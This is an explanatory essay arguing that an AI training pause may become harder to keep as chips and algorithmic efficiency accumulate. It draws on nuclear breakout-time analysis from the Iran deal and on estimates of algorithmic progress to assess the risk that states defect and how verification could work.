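# Why an AI Pause Might Become Harder to Keep the Longer It Lasts

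## What an AI pause stops and what keeps growing

An AI pause is an agreed halt to training AI systems more capable than the best that already exist. Companies could agree to one among themselves, but most detailed proposals concern governments, especially those of the United States and China. A pause on training need not stop chip production or research into ways to train better systems with the same equipment. Some writers conclude that a pause gets harder to keep the longer it lasts, because chips and better training methods accumulate while the systems in use stay the same, which increases the potential gain from breaking the agreement.

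No government has agreed to a pause, but the idea became more politically realistic in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. On 12 September, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The occasion was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wants a slowdown rather than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

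Plans for a halt already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft text. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, summarises Plan A, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Diplomacy has been far more limited. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, President Trump opposed global AI rules at a summit in Shenzhen where President Xi urged coordination on safety, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

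### What a training run uses

Developers build a frontier system in a training run. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model until it does well on its training data and tasks. A run uses chips, time, data and algorithms, meaning the methods that turn the other inputs into a capable model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the chips perform. One such operation is a FLOP, and the total is a simple product:

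FLOP in a run = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Newer chips are faster, so analysts count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A country's total can grow because it has more chips or because each new chip does more.

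Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute (computing power) yields. When it doubles, the same capability needs half as much compute. A better method therefore has much the same effect as more chips, without anyone having to manufacture or ship them.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists the main limits that a pause agreement could set. The agreement could freeze every company at its current level, or let companies that are behind catch up with the leader but go no further. It could forbid a defined dangerous capability. It could also limit the chips that one owner may hold, or impose a training cap, a legal limit on the FLOP that a training run may use.

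Most of these rules would let people keep using existing models, so a company that stopped training would still have customers and a reason to buy more chips. Gan divides a developer's compute between serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research, which all draw on the same chips, so the company could later turn much of its stock back to training. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps growing during a pause, but an agreement could prevent this. *AI breakout time* notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the densest chips, about 60 machines a year. Governments could therefore restrict production at a single point, though the chips already in data centres would remain.

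Training methods are harder to freeze because they are ideas, and researchers can test many of them in experiments far below any likely cap. According to the LessWrong post, a strict pause would probably ban research on algorithmic efficiency and stop most of it, but some illicit work would probably continue and its results would probably leak. However, *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that some algorithmic improvements become possible or worthwhile only at larger scale. A training cap would hold those back. Data may also accumulate, since using existing models produces material for training later ones.

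### Overhang

Overhang is the gap between the most capable AI that developers have trained and the most capable AI they could train with existing chips and methods. AI Impacts suggests measuring this gap in orders of magnitude of training compute.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents when a pause begins and has just used all of them for 90 days to train the world's best model. Over the next two years, its chip capacity quadruples, and so does algorithmic efficiency. Suppose also that the agreement forbids a stronger system that would have taken ten times as much compute as that model when the pause began.

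| | Start of the pause | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| FLOP in a 90-day run on all chips | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| FLOP needed to match the best existing model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| FLOP needed for the forbidden system | 3 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Days to train the forbidden system on all chips | 900 | 56 |
| Chips needed to train it in 90 days | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

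The overhang is zero at the start of the pause. After two years, a 90-day training run could use 16 times the compute needed to match the best existing model, an overhang of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Capability does not rise in proportion to compute, so the resulting model would not be 16 times as capable.

The real gap would probably be smaller than this multiplication implies. AI Impacts contrasts two simple pictures of a pause. In one, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers return to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, developers resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a two-year pause delays progress by two years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. Developers learn by doing, so a team would do better on a 10²⁸ FLOP training run if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. They would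 lose that practice during a pause, along with the revenue, investment and better research tools that stronger models would have brought.

### From a jump to a temptation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. One objection, known as the overhang argument, concerned what would happen after the pause. Critics argued that chips and methods would accumulate during the pause and that capabilities would leap when it ended, leaving less time to study each new level than steady progress would have left.

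According to AI Impacts, such a leap can happen only if progress can catch up with where it would have been and somebody evades the limit or suddenly reverses it. If the limit is stable and nobody can get round it, AI Impacts concludes, overhang does not matter, because what developers would do without the limit makes no difference. AI Impacts also lists ways a limit might end. It could expire, a condition for lifting it could be met, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a shock from a foreign rival.

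That list leaves out the size of the overhang. Adding it makes a second claim, that the prospect of the jump gives parties a reason to end the pause. If that claim is right, nobody can assume a stable pause and then dismiss overhang as harmless, because overhang partly determines whether the pause is stable.

This second claim came up in the 2023 debate when participants discussed long pauses. Opponents of an indefinite moratorium argued that any country could break it and grow enormously rich, and they compared the problem with tax havens, which persist because a single country gains by undercutting the rest. They added that better chips and algorithms would keep lowering the cost of training, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. But the debate also produced a reason to think that overhang, which can tempt a party to leave a pause, could also keep it in one. A government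 that foresees a sudden jump may be afraid to lift the pause, and may extend it or relax it only very slowly.

The two claims need separate evidence. A pause could run its full term without anyone being tempted to break it and still end in a jump. The temptation could also grow for years while enforcement held and no jump ever came. Both claims depend on developers being able to catch up fairly quickly, so evidence that they cannot would weaken both.

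### Two forms of defection

Defection means breaking the pause, either secretly or openly. In a secret breakout, a party pretends to comply while it trains a forbidden system, either on chips that inspectors do not know about or on declared chips whose use it misreports. In an open withdrawal, a party announces that it is leaving and resumes training. Ending an agreement as planned does not count as defection.

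An agreement may allow countries to withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed term with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. A country that used the right to withdraw as a pretext would still be defecting.

How overhang helps a country depends on whether it breaks the pause secretly or withdraws openly. A secret defector can use only the compute it can hide, so a large national stock of chips helps only if some of it escapes inspection. A country that withdraws openly can use all its chips at once, but its rivals learn of the decision immediately and can restart too. Its advantage then depends on how far ahead its chips, methods and preparations put it.

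Distrust, as well as greed, can lead a country to break a pause. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If Beijing restrained its developers but believed American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have strong reason to defect. A growing overhang makes that belief more alarming, because a rival that did cheat could get further.

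### A bigger prize, a shorter dash, a cheaper dash

Overhang could raise the temptation to defect in three ways. First, the defector would gain more. In the example above, a party that broke the pause on its first day and trained for 90 days would get a model about as good as the one it already had. Two years later, the same 90 days would allow the equivalent of 16 times as much training, while rivals' best models would not have improved. The larger stock of chips could also run more copies of the new model after training.

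Defection also becomes more tempting when a breakout takes less time. A breakout is a defector's dash to a forbidden capability before others can stop or match it, and in the example the time it takes falls from 900 days to 56. A defector might not care how far past the limit it could eventually go, so long as it could get past before anyone reacted. *AI breakout time* treats a fast breakout as the main danger, and recommends lowering the permitted level of capability if a leaked method makes training more efficient. It follows the example of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb.

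Finally, the dash takes less computing power over time. Training the forbidden system in 90 days takes a million H100-equivalents at the start of the example and 250,000 two years later. As the number falls, smaller states and private groups become able to attempt it, including some that never joined the agreement. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. AI Impacts likewise considers runs above 10²⁶ FLOP much easier to monitor than all runs above 10²⁰. A treaty between two governments could fail for this reason even if both remained satisfied with it.

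### The argument in four premises

The argument that a pause becomes harder to keep with time rests on four premises. If all four hold, the temptation to defect grows the longer the pause lasts. Some pauses could still survive, because a temptation that starts low can rise for years before it outweighs the reasons for staying.

1. The gap widens during a pause. Chips, training methods or both improve while the best trained system does not.
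2. A wider gap gives a defector more, sooner or more cheaply. Developers must be able to turn extra compute and better methods into capability without a long period of relearning.
3. Detection and response do not keep pace. Inspectors may get better at finding forbidden training, and governments quicker to act on what they find, but by less than the defector's position improves.
4. The value of staying in does not rise enough to compensate. Safety research done during the pause, for example, could make continued cooperation worth more to each party, and the premise is that such gains are too small to offset the growing reward for leaving.

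## Breakout time in arms control

Specialists in nuclear arms control have argued since the early 1960s about whether detection and response can keep up with a cheater. In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" The debate at the time was about a nuclear test ban, and mostly about whether instruments could catch a secret explosion. Iklé thought detection was only part of the problem. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), he argued that even a high chance of being caught will not deter a country that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". In an earlier study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) had written that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator fears that the consequences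 will outweigh the gains.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly, and he doubted that economic and political sanctions would work without military measures behind them. He divided military measures into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement. They deter weakly, because a cheater gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than before the agreement if it is caught. Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied, but the country that imposes them has to spend more on its military and risks an arms race.

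If one country breaks an AI pause and the others only restart their own training, their response is a restorative measure. By Iklé's reasoning, it would be a weak deterrent, and it might not restore the balance if the defector had already gained a long lead.

### The three-part test

The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow turned Iklé's question into a practical test. A government must collect enough information about what the other side is doing, judge whether any cheating it finds or may have missed would matter, and be able to respond before the cheater benefits.

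To check compliance, the United States and Russia used their own intelligence, exchanged data and inspected each other's sites, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) describe in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*. Deciding which violations matter takes judgement because no inspection system gives certainty. In a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Krass therefore asks what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. A handful of hidden missiles might violate a treaty without changing the balance between two countries that each have thousands of warheads.

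Governments can disagree about how much uncertainty to accept even when they have the same technical evidence. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about tolerable doubt and that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

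Politics can also slow a response, and a cheater can use the time that others spend arguing about the evidence. In a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, Edward Ifft lists who decides whether an activity is illegal as one of the basic questions of verification. The parties to the US–Russian treaties set up standing bodies to settle such questions, and Podvig and Woolf found that success often depended more on political considerations than on technical ones.

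### Breakout time and the response window

Breakout time is the time from the start of a breakout to the forbidden capability. It starts when the defector starts, whether or not anyone notices. The response window is the time within which others must detect the breakout for their response still to work:

response window = breakout time − time a response takes

Suppose a response takes four months from detection to effect. If breakout time is 12 months, inspectors have eight months to detect a breakout. If breakout time falls to six months, they have two, so halving breakout time cuts the time they have by three quarters. If it falls to three months, even instant detection comes too late.

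A government can widen the window by lengthening the breakout time or by responding faster. More frequent inspections don't widen the window, but they make detection within it more likely. Under the guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, inspectors normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). A country with a breakout time of one week could complete its breakout between two visits.

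### How the Iran deal lengthened the dash

The best-known use of breakout time is in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and intrusive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators had instructions to extend Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The text of the deal does not mention this target, according to an earlier version of a Congressional Research Service paper. Negotiators used the target to work out how strict the limits on equipment and material had to be.

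Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. Fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Gas centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. For Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that analysts often use the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms. In simplified form:

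breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does per month)

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates breakout time for different numbers of IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuge. Breakout would take 6.8 months with the 9,000 that were running in October 2015, ten months with the 6,104 that the deal let Iran keep installed, and a year with the 5,060 that it let Iran operate. Multiplying centrifuges by months gives about 61,000 centrifuge-months in each case, so the estimates treat the work as fixed and divide it among fewer centrifuges.

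Cutting the number of centrifuges would not have lengthened Iran's breakout time enough on its own. Before an interim agreement in 2013, analysts put that time at two to three months. Reducing the running centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 would have multiplied it by about 1.8, to only four or five months. Iran could move faster than its number of centrifuges alone would have allowed because it already had a large stock of partly enriched uranium.

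A stock of uranium enriched to 20% shortens breakout time because most of the enrichment work comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 20% enrichment it has four, so the centrifuges have already removed nearly all the unwanted material. The Arms Control Association estimates that reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. If the whole job takes 61,000 machine-months, a country that already has enough 20% material for a bomb has only about 6,100 left to do. Even 5,060 machines would finish in about five weeks.

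The deal therefore limited the stock as well. Iran had held about 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it enriched to close to 20%, according to Defense One. The deal allowed 300 kilograms at no more than 3.67%, far too little for one bomb even after further enrichment. A limit on the stock alone would also have failed. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, estimated that Iran could have made enough material for one bomb from natural uranium in three months or less if it had used all 15,000 of its installed IR-1 centrifuges and some second-generation ones.

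Critics asked why a country racing to build a bomb would use only the centrifuges it was permitted to run. Iran could keep about 14,000 more in storage, mainly as spares. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* accepts that Iran would use them, but replies that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes considerable time, so stored machines would add to a country's capacity only after a delay.

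According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the one-year estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A longer breakout time at declared sites could not stop Iran from using a secret one, so the deal relied on inspections to address that risk, including a right for the IAEA to visit undeclared sites.

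### Why research on centrifuges mattered

Breakout time depends on both the number of centrifuges and their efficiency. Olli Heinonen, a former chief inspector at the IAEA, wrote for the Washington Institute in 2015 that research on advanced centrifuges was perhaps the most important threat to a one-year breakout time. According to estimates he cited, the new designs might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1, though getting them to work on a semi-industrial scale would probably take at least three years.

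If they were ten times as efficient, 5,060 centrifuges could do in about five weeks what would otherwise take a year. At twenty times the efficiency, they would need only about 18 days. Iran would not need more centrifuges or more uranium. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* starts from the breakout time instead and finds that a four-week breakout would require 13 times the permitted enrichment capacity.

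The deal addressed this by letting Iran enrich uranium only with its least capable machines and by restricting research on better ones. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* adds that agreed limits on deploying advanced centrifuges in years 11 to 13 would have kept total capacity the same, so Iran could have installed better machines only by running fewer machines overall.

### The expiry objection

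Most of these limits had end dates. The limit on operating centrifuges was set to last ten years, and the limits on the uranium stock and enrichment level were set to last 15. Opponents argued that Iran could comply until the limits expired and end up closer to a bomb than before.

President Obama acknowledged the problem in April 2015, before the negotiations had finished. He described a "more relevant fear" that by years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and breakout time "would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015). The public broadcaster BTPM (2015) reported that John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, was among those who took this as a sign of the plan's weakness. That August, Obama gave a milder estimate, saying that after 15 years breakout time would return roughly to its 2015 level,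 "a matter of months" (TheBlaze, 2015). He added that practical breakout takes longer than theoretical breakout, since a country also has to build a weapon and fit it to a missile.

Obama defended the deal in April by arguing that Iran's breakout time was already only two or three months, and that the deal would keep it at a year or more for over a decade. By the end, he said, the United States would know much more about Iran's programme, and a future president would have the same options for responding. This bears on the third premise of the argument about AI pauses, because breakout time can fall while detection improves. A shorter breakout time therefore does not by itself show that cheating has become more attractive. Negotiators were also trying to speed up the response to cheating. Obama said they were designing a way to restore sanctions that no single member of the UN Security Council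 could block.

The objection outlasted his presidency. When President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, he gave the expiry dates as one of several reasons. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, still raises the objection in 2026. Its *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* describes the deal as having "permitted a massive future expansion of the program".

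### When breakout time actually shrank

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Iran nuclear deal would have kept breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, and the first of the relevant limits was due to expire in January 2026. The United States withdrew in May 2018, more than seven years before that date. In January 2019, while Iran was keeping to the limits, American intelligence still estimated breakout time at about 12 months. Iran began to exceed the limits later that year.

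| Date | Estimated time to enough material for one bomb | State of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim agreement | 2–3 months | None |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | US has left; Iran complying |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Iran exceeding the limits |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | Most monitoring under the deal over |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Enrichment far beyond the limits |

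The first three estimates come from the Arms Control Association and the last two from the Congressional Research Service. They show that breakout time collapsed after the deal broke down. The decline that critics had predicted under the deal never had time to occur, so the Iranian case cannot show whether Iran would have kept to the agreement as its limits expired.

The Iran nuclear deal does show that a forecast can help end an agreement. The United States, which feared that Iran's breakout time would later shrink, left while it was still a year. A growing overhang could end an AI pause in the same way. One government might leave early because it expected its rival to be in a stronger position later, even if the rival had done nothing wrong.

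Some of the reduction in breakout time was permanent. American officials said that even if Iran had returned to every limit in the deal, its breakout time would have stayed below a year, because its engineers had learned from operating more advanced centrifuges. Shipping uranium abroad or dismantling machines does not remove that knowledge.

From 2022, Iran could have made enough material for one bomb within about a week, yet a public American intelligence assessment in 2025 still found that it was not building a nuclear weapon. In a 2020 paper, the Arms Control Association had warned that breakout time measures a country's capability but not its intent. A single untested bomb has little military value, and a country that wants several needs more time and runs a greater risk of discovery. The association also warned in the paper that a focus on breakout time could be used to justify a military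 strike.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its nuclear programme have not succeeded so far. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies credits the strikes with setting the programme back further than diplomacy did, but the Arms Control Association argues that bombs cannot destroy Iranian scientists' knowledge.

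Nobody can now check a public estimate of Iran's breakout time, because too many inputs are unknown. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and since June 2025 the IAEA has been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Its director general has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. In November 2026 the agency also told member states that it did not know exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). US and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. Iran says talks on inspections cannot go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks, so attacks meant to stop a breakout have made any future breakout harder to detect.

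### From centrifuges to chips

The closest parallel with AI is in how breakout time is calculated. Chips correspond to centrifuges, and a better training method has the same effect as a more efficient centrifuge. An agreement that counted chips but ignored training methods would have the weakness that Heinonen saw in a limit on centrifuge numbers. The equipment is also large enough to inspect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws its lessons mainly for AI development that uses thousands of chips. Daley notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible and that an agreement could require operators to hand over records of use.

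Verifying AI could be easier than verifying nuclear weapons in one respect. A nuclear inspector may have to look at a weapon whose design is secret. For AI, Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party prove it ran a particular computation on its private data without showing the data. But Daley thinks that every added measure of assurance may expose something valuable, and that better analysis lets an inspector infer more than the agreement intended.

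Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear weapons because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, such as one able to take over AI research. Physicists know roughly how much highly enriched uranium a bomb needs, so analysts of Iran argued about how quickly it could produce that amount and rarely about how much it would need. If the estimate of the FLOP required for a dangerous AI system is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is breakout time. Governments can write a threshold into a treaty, but it might be far above or below the level at which training becomes dangerous.

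Software also differs from uranium. A kilogram of uranium is in one place, where inspectors can weigh it repeatedly, and a country that ships it abroad no longer has it. A company can hand over a model or a training method and still keep a copy. Iran would have needed to turn its uranium into metal, build a weapon and fit it to a missile, then repeat the work for each further bomb, whereas the owner of a newly trained model can run as many copies as its chips allow.

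*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, with James McKeon) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that AI writers often confuse: IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian, and arms control, in which states agree on limits and check each other. Iran's breakout time worried several governments far more powerful than Iran. But in a pause between the United States and China, each would be both a possible defector and the main enforcer, and the quickest response to the other's breakout might be to break out as well.

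The two governments also would not necessarily have the same reasons for restraint as nuclear rivals. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties rest partly on both sides accepting that they are vulnerable and that neither can win, whereas a large enough lead in AI might last. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) goes further and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

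Panda and McKeon think nuclear experience is still useful for verification, but they warn AI specialists against designing for the worst case. Governments find the worst case harder to set aside when the possible harm is greater. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, shaped American planning throughout the Cold War. Breakout estimates encourage worst-case thinking because analysts often assume that every machine works and every step goes smoothly. For Iran, the known machines and quantity of uranium limited how short the estimate could be. Someone assuming the worst about AI can suppose that the forbidden system is one undiscovered method away. Breakout time would then be close to zero under any agreement, so no pause could meet a standard based on it.

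## How breakout time could shrink during an AI pause

With chips in place of centrifuges and FLOP in place of enrichment work, the formula used for Iran becomes:

breakout time = FLOP needed for the target capability ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

A chip's useful speed is the speed it achieves in a real training run, which is well below its peak. Breakout time halves when better algorithms halve the FLOP needed, when chips' useful speed doubles, or when a defector gains control of twice as many chips.

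### A worked example

Suppose a government has a secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A system banned under the pause takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly as much as the largest training runs of 2025. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so training would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, training the same system three years into the pause takes an eighth as many FLOP, and the run lasts about 36 days. With twice as many chips, it lasts about 18 days. The table repeats the calculation for slower algorithmic progress and for no progress. Its last column shows when the run becomes shorter than the four-month response time in the earlier example.

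| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Run on 10,000 chips | Run on 20,000 chips | Run on 10,000 chips falls below four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 145 days | Never |
| 1.57 times | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 75 days | 37 days | After 23 months |
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 36 days | 18 days | After 15 months |

The slower rate comes from small experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Dwarkesh Patel and Han published in September 2026. Even at that rate, the response window closes less than two years into the pause. If algorithms stand still, the cluster's breakout time depends only on its chips. An agreement that froze algorithms and kept new chips out of the cluster would therefore hold its breakout time at 290 days. The gap would not widen, so the argument's first premise would be false.

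The formula covers only the final training run. A defector also has to assemble data, get software working across thousands of chips and turn the raw model into a usable one. Suppose this takes another 120 days, whatever the year. Breakout time then falls from 410 days to 156, a factor of 2.6 instead of eight. This preparation time weakens the second premise, but a government could do some of the work in advance, through research that the agreement permits.

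The inputs are also uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group behind the draft treaty described earlier, says in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. That implies about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second per chip, which is faster than assumed above and would shorten the 290-day run to about 117 days. An error in the number of FLOP the forbidden system needs matters more. If it needs only a tenth of the number assumed, breakout time is already as short as it would be after three years and four months of yearly doubling.

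### Faster chips and more of them

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. If compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, a fixed budget buys about 3.4 times as much compute after three years.

Growth in total compute helps a secret cluster only if someone adds new chips to it that inspectors miss, but a country preparing to withdraw openly benefits from every chip its companies install. In Gan's model, total compute doubles every six months, which would multiply it by 64 in three years. An agreement that stopped chip production would prevent most of this growth, and breakout time would then shrink mainly because of better algorithms.

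### How fast training methods have improved

For some years, most writers used the estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. This estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's central estimate as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A 2022 study of image recognition had found a halving time of nine months.

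More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 standard tests to give 179 models scores on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms and data:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures quality. The estimates of k come from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. They averaged 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This result is very sensitive to k. One family of Meta's models implies a factor of four and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from one, meaning no progress, to 50.

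*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a similar rate, with training efficiency doubling about every 4.5 months, or growing a little over sixfold a year. Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 and the 2025 studies, gives a higher figure in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. This figure includes gains from better data and post-training, the later stages of training that make a raw model more useful. At sixfold a year, the 290-day run would take less than four months if it started half a year into the pause.

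Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep training compute secret, and tests become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods. He also accepts a criticism that the statistical method behind the older estimate could make growth look up to nine times faster than it was. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in 2026, argues that the apparent agreement between three estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, is misleading because they measure different things. One measures the cost of running models, which does not directly affect how long a breakout takes.

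The highest estimates concern catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by MIRI's Aaron Scher, tracks how the least compute used to reach each of several scores fell from 2023 to 2025. Scher reports that it fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how he averages across the scores. The factors for individual scores range from about two to about 30,000 a year. Some commenters on the post took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and Scher himself settles on a factor of 20 a year, with a range of two to 200.

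Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but doesn't let anyone reach a higher capability with the same compute. A defector trying to surpass every existing model would have no stronger model to distill. Scher's rate is therefore too fast for breakout to a new capability. It fits better where a training cap lies below the level of existing models, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and someone wants a private model with the same capabilities as those models.

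### Would methods keep improving under a cap?

All these rates come from years when developers kept training larger models. A pause would end that. The main objection to the prediction that breakout time would shrink is that algorithmic progress would also slow, because researchers need compute to discover better methods and some methods help only at large scale.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in two openly released families of models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, though testing them could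 still require many chips. Capping research compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s.

Barnett's figures understate the compute developers used, because the published experiments leave out failures and later tests at larger scale. But the figures may overstate what developers would have needed under a cap, since researchers would then use compute more sparingly. His list also covers only past innovations, and the compute behind new ones has been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding those that need almost no compute. MIRI's draft treaty sets the same limit on a single training run, and Barnett thinks a cap at this level might slow progress. The treaty would block fewer innovations than this comparison implies,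 though, because he adds together all the experiments behind an innovation and the treaty counts each run separately.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the benefit appears only in large runs. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten. The move from LSTMs (an older design that processes text one piece at a time) to Transformers became more valuable as runs grew, and so did a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data.

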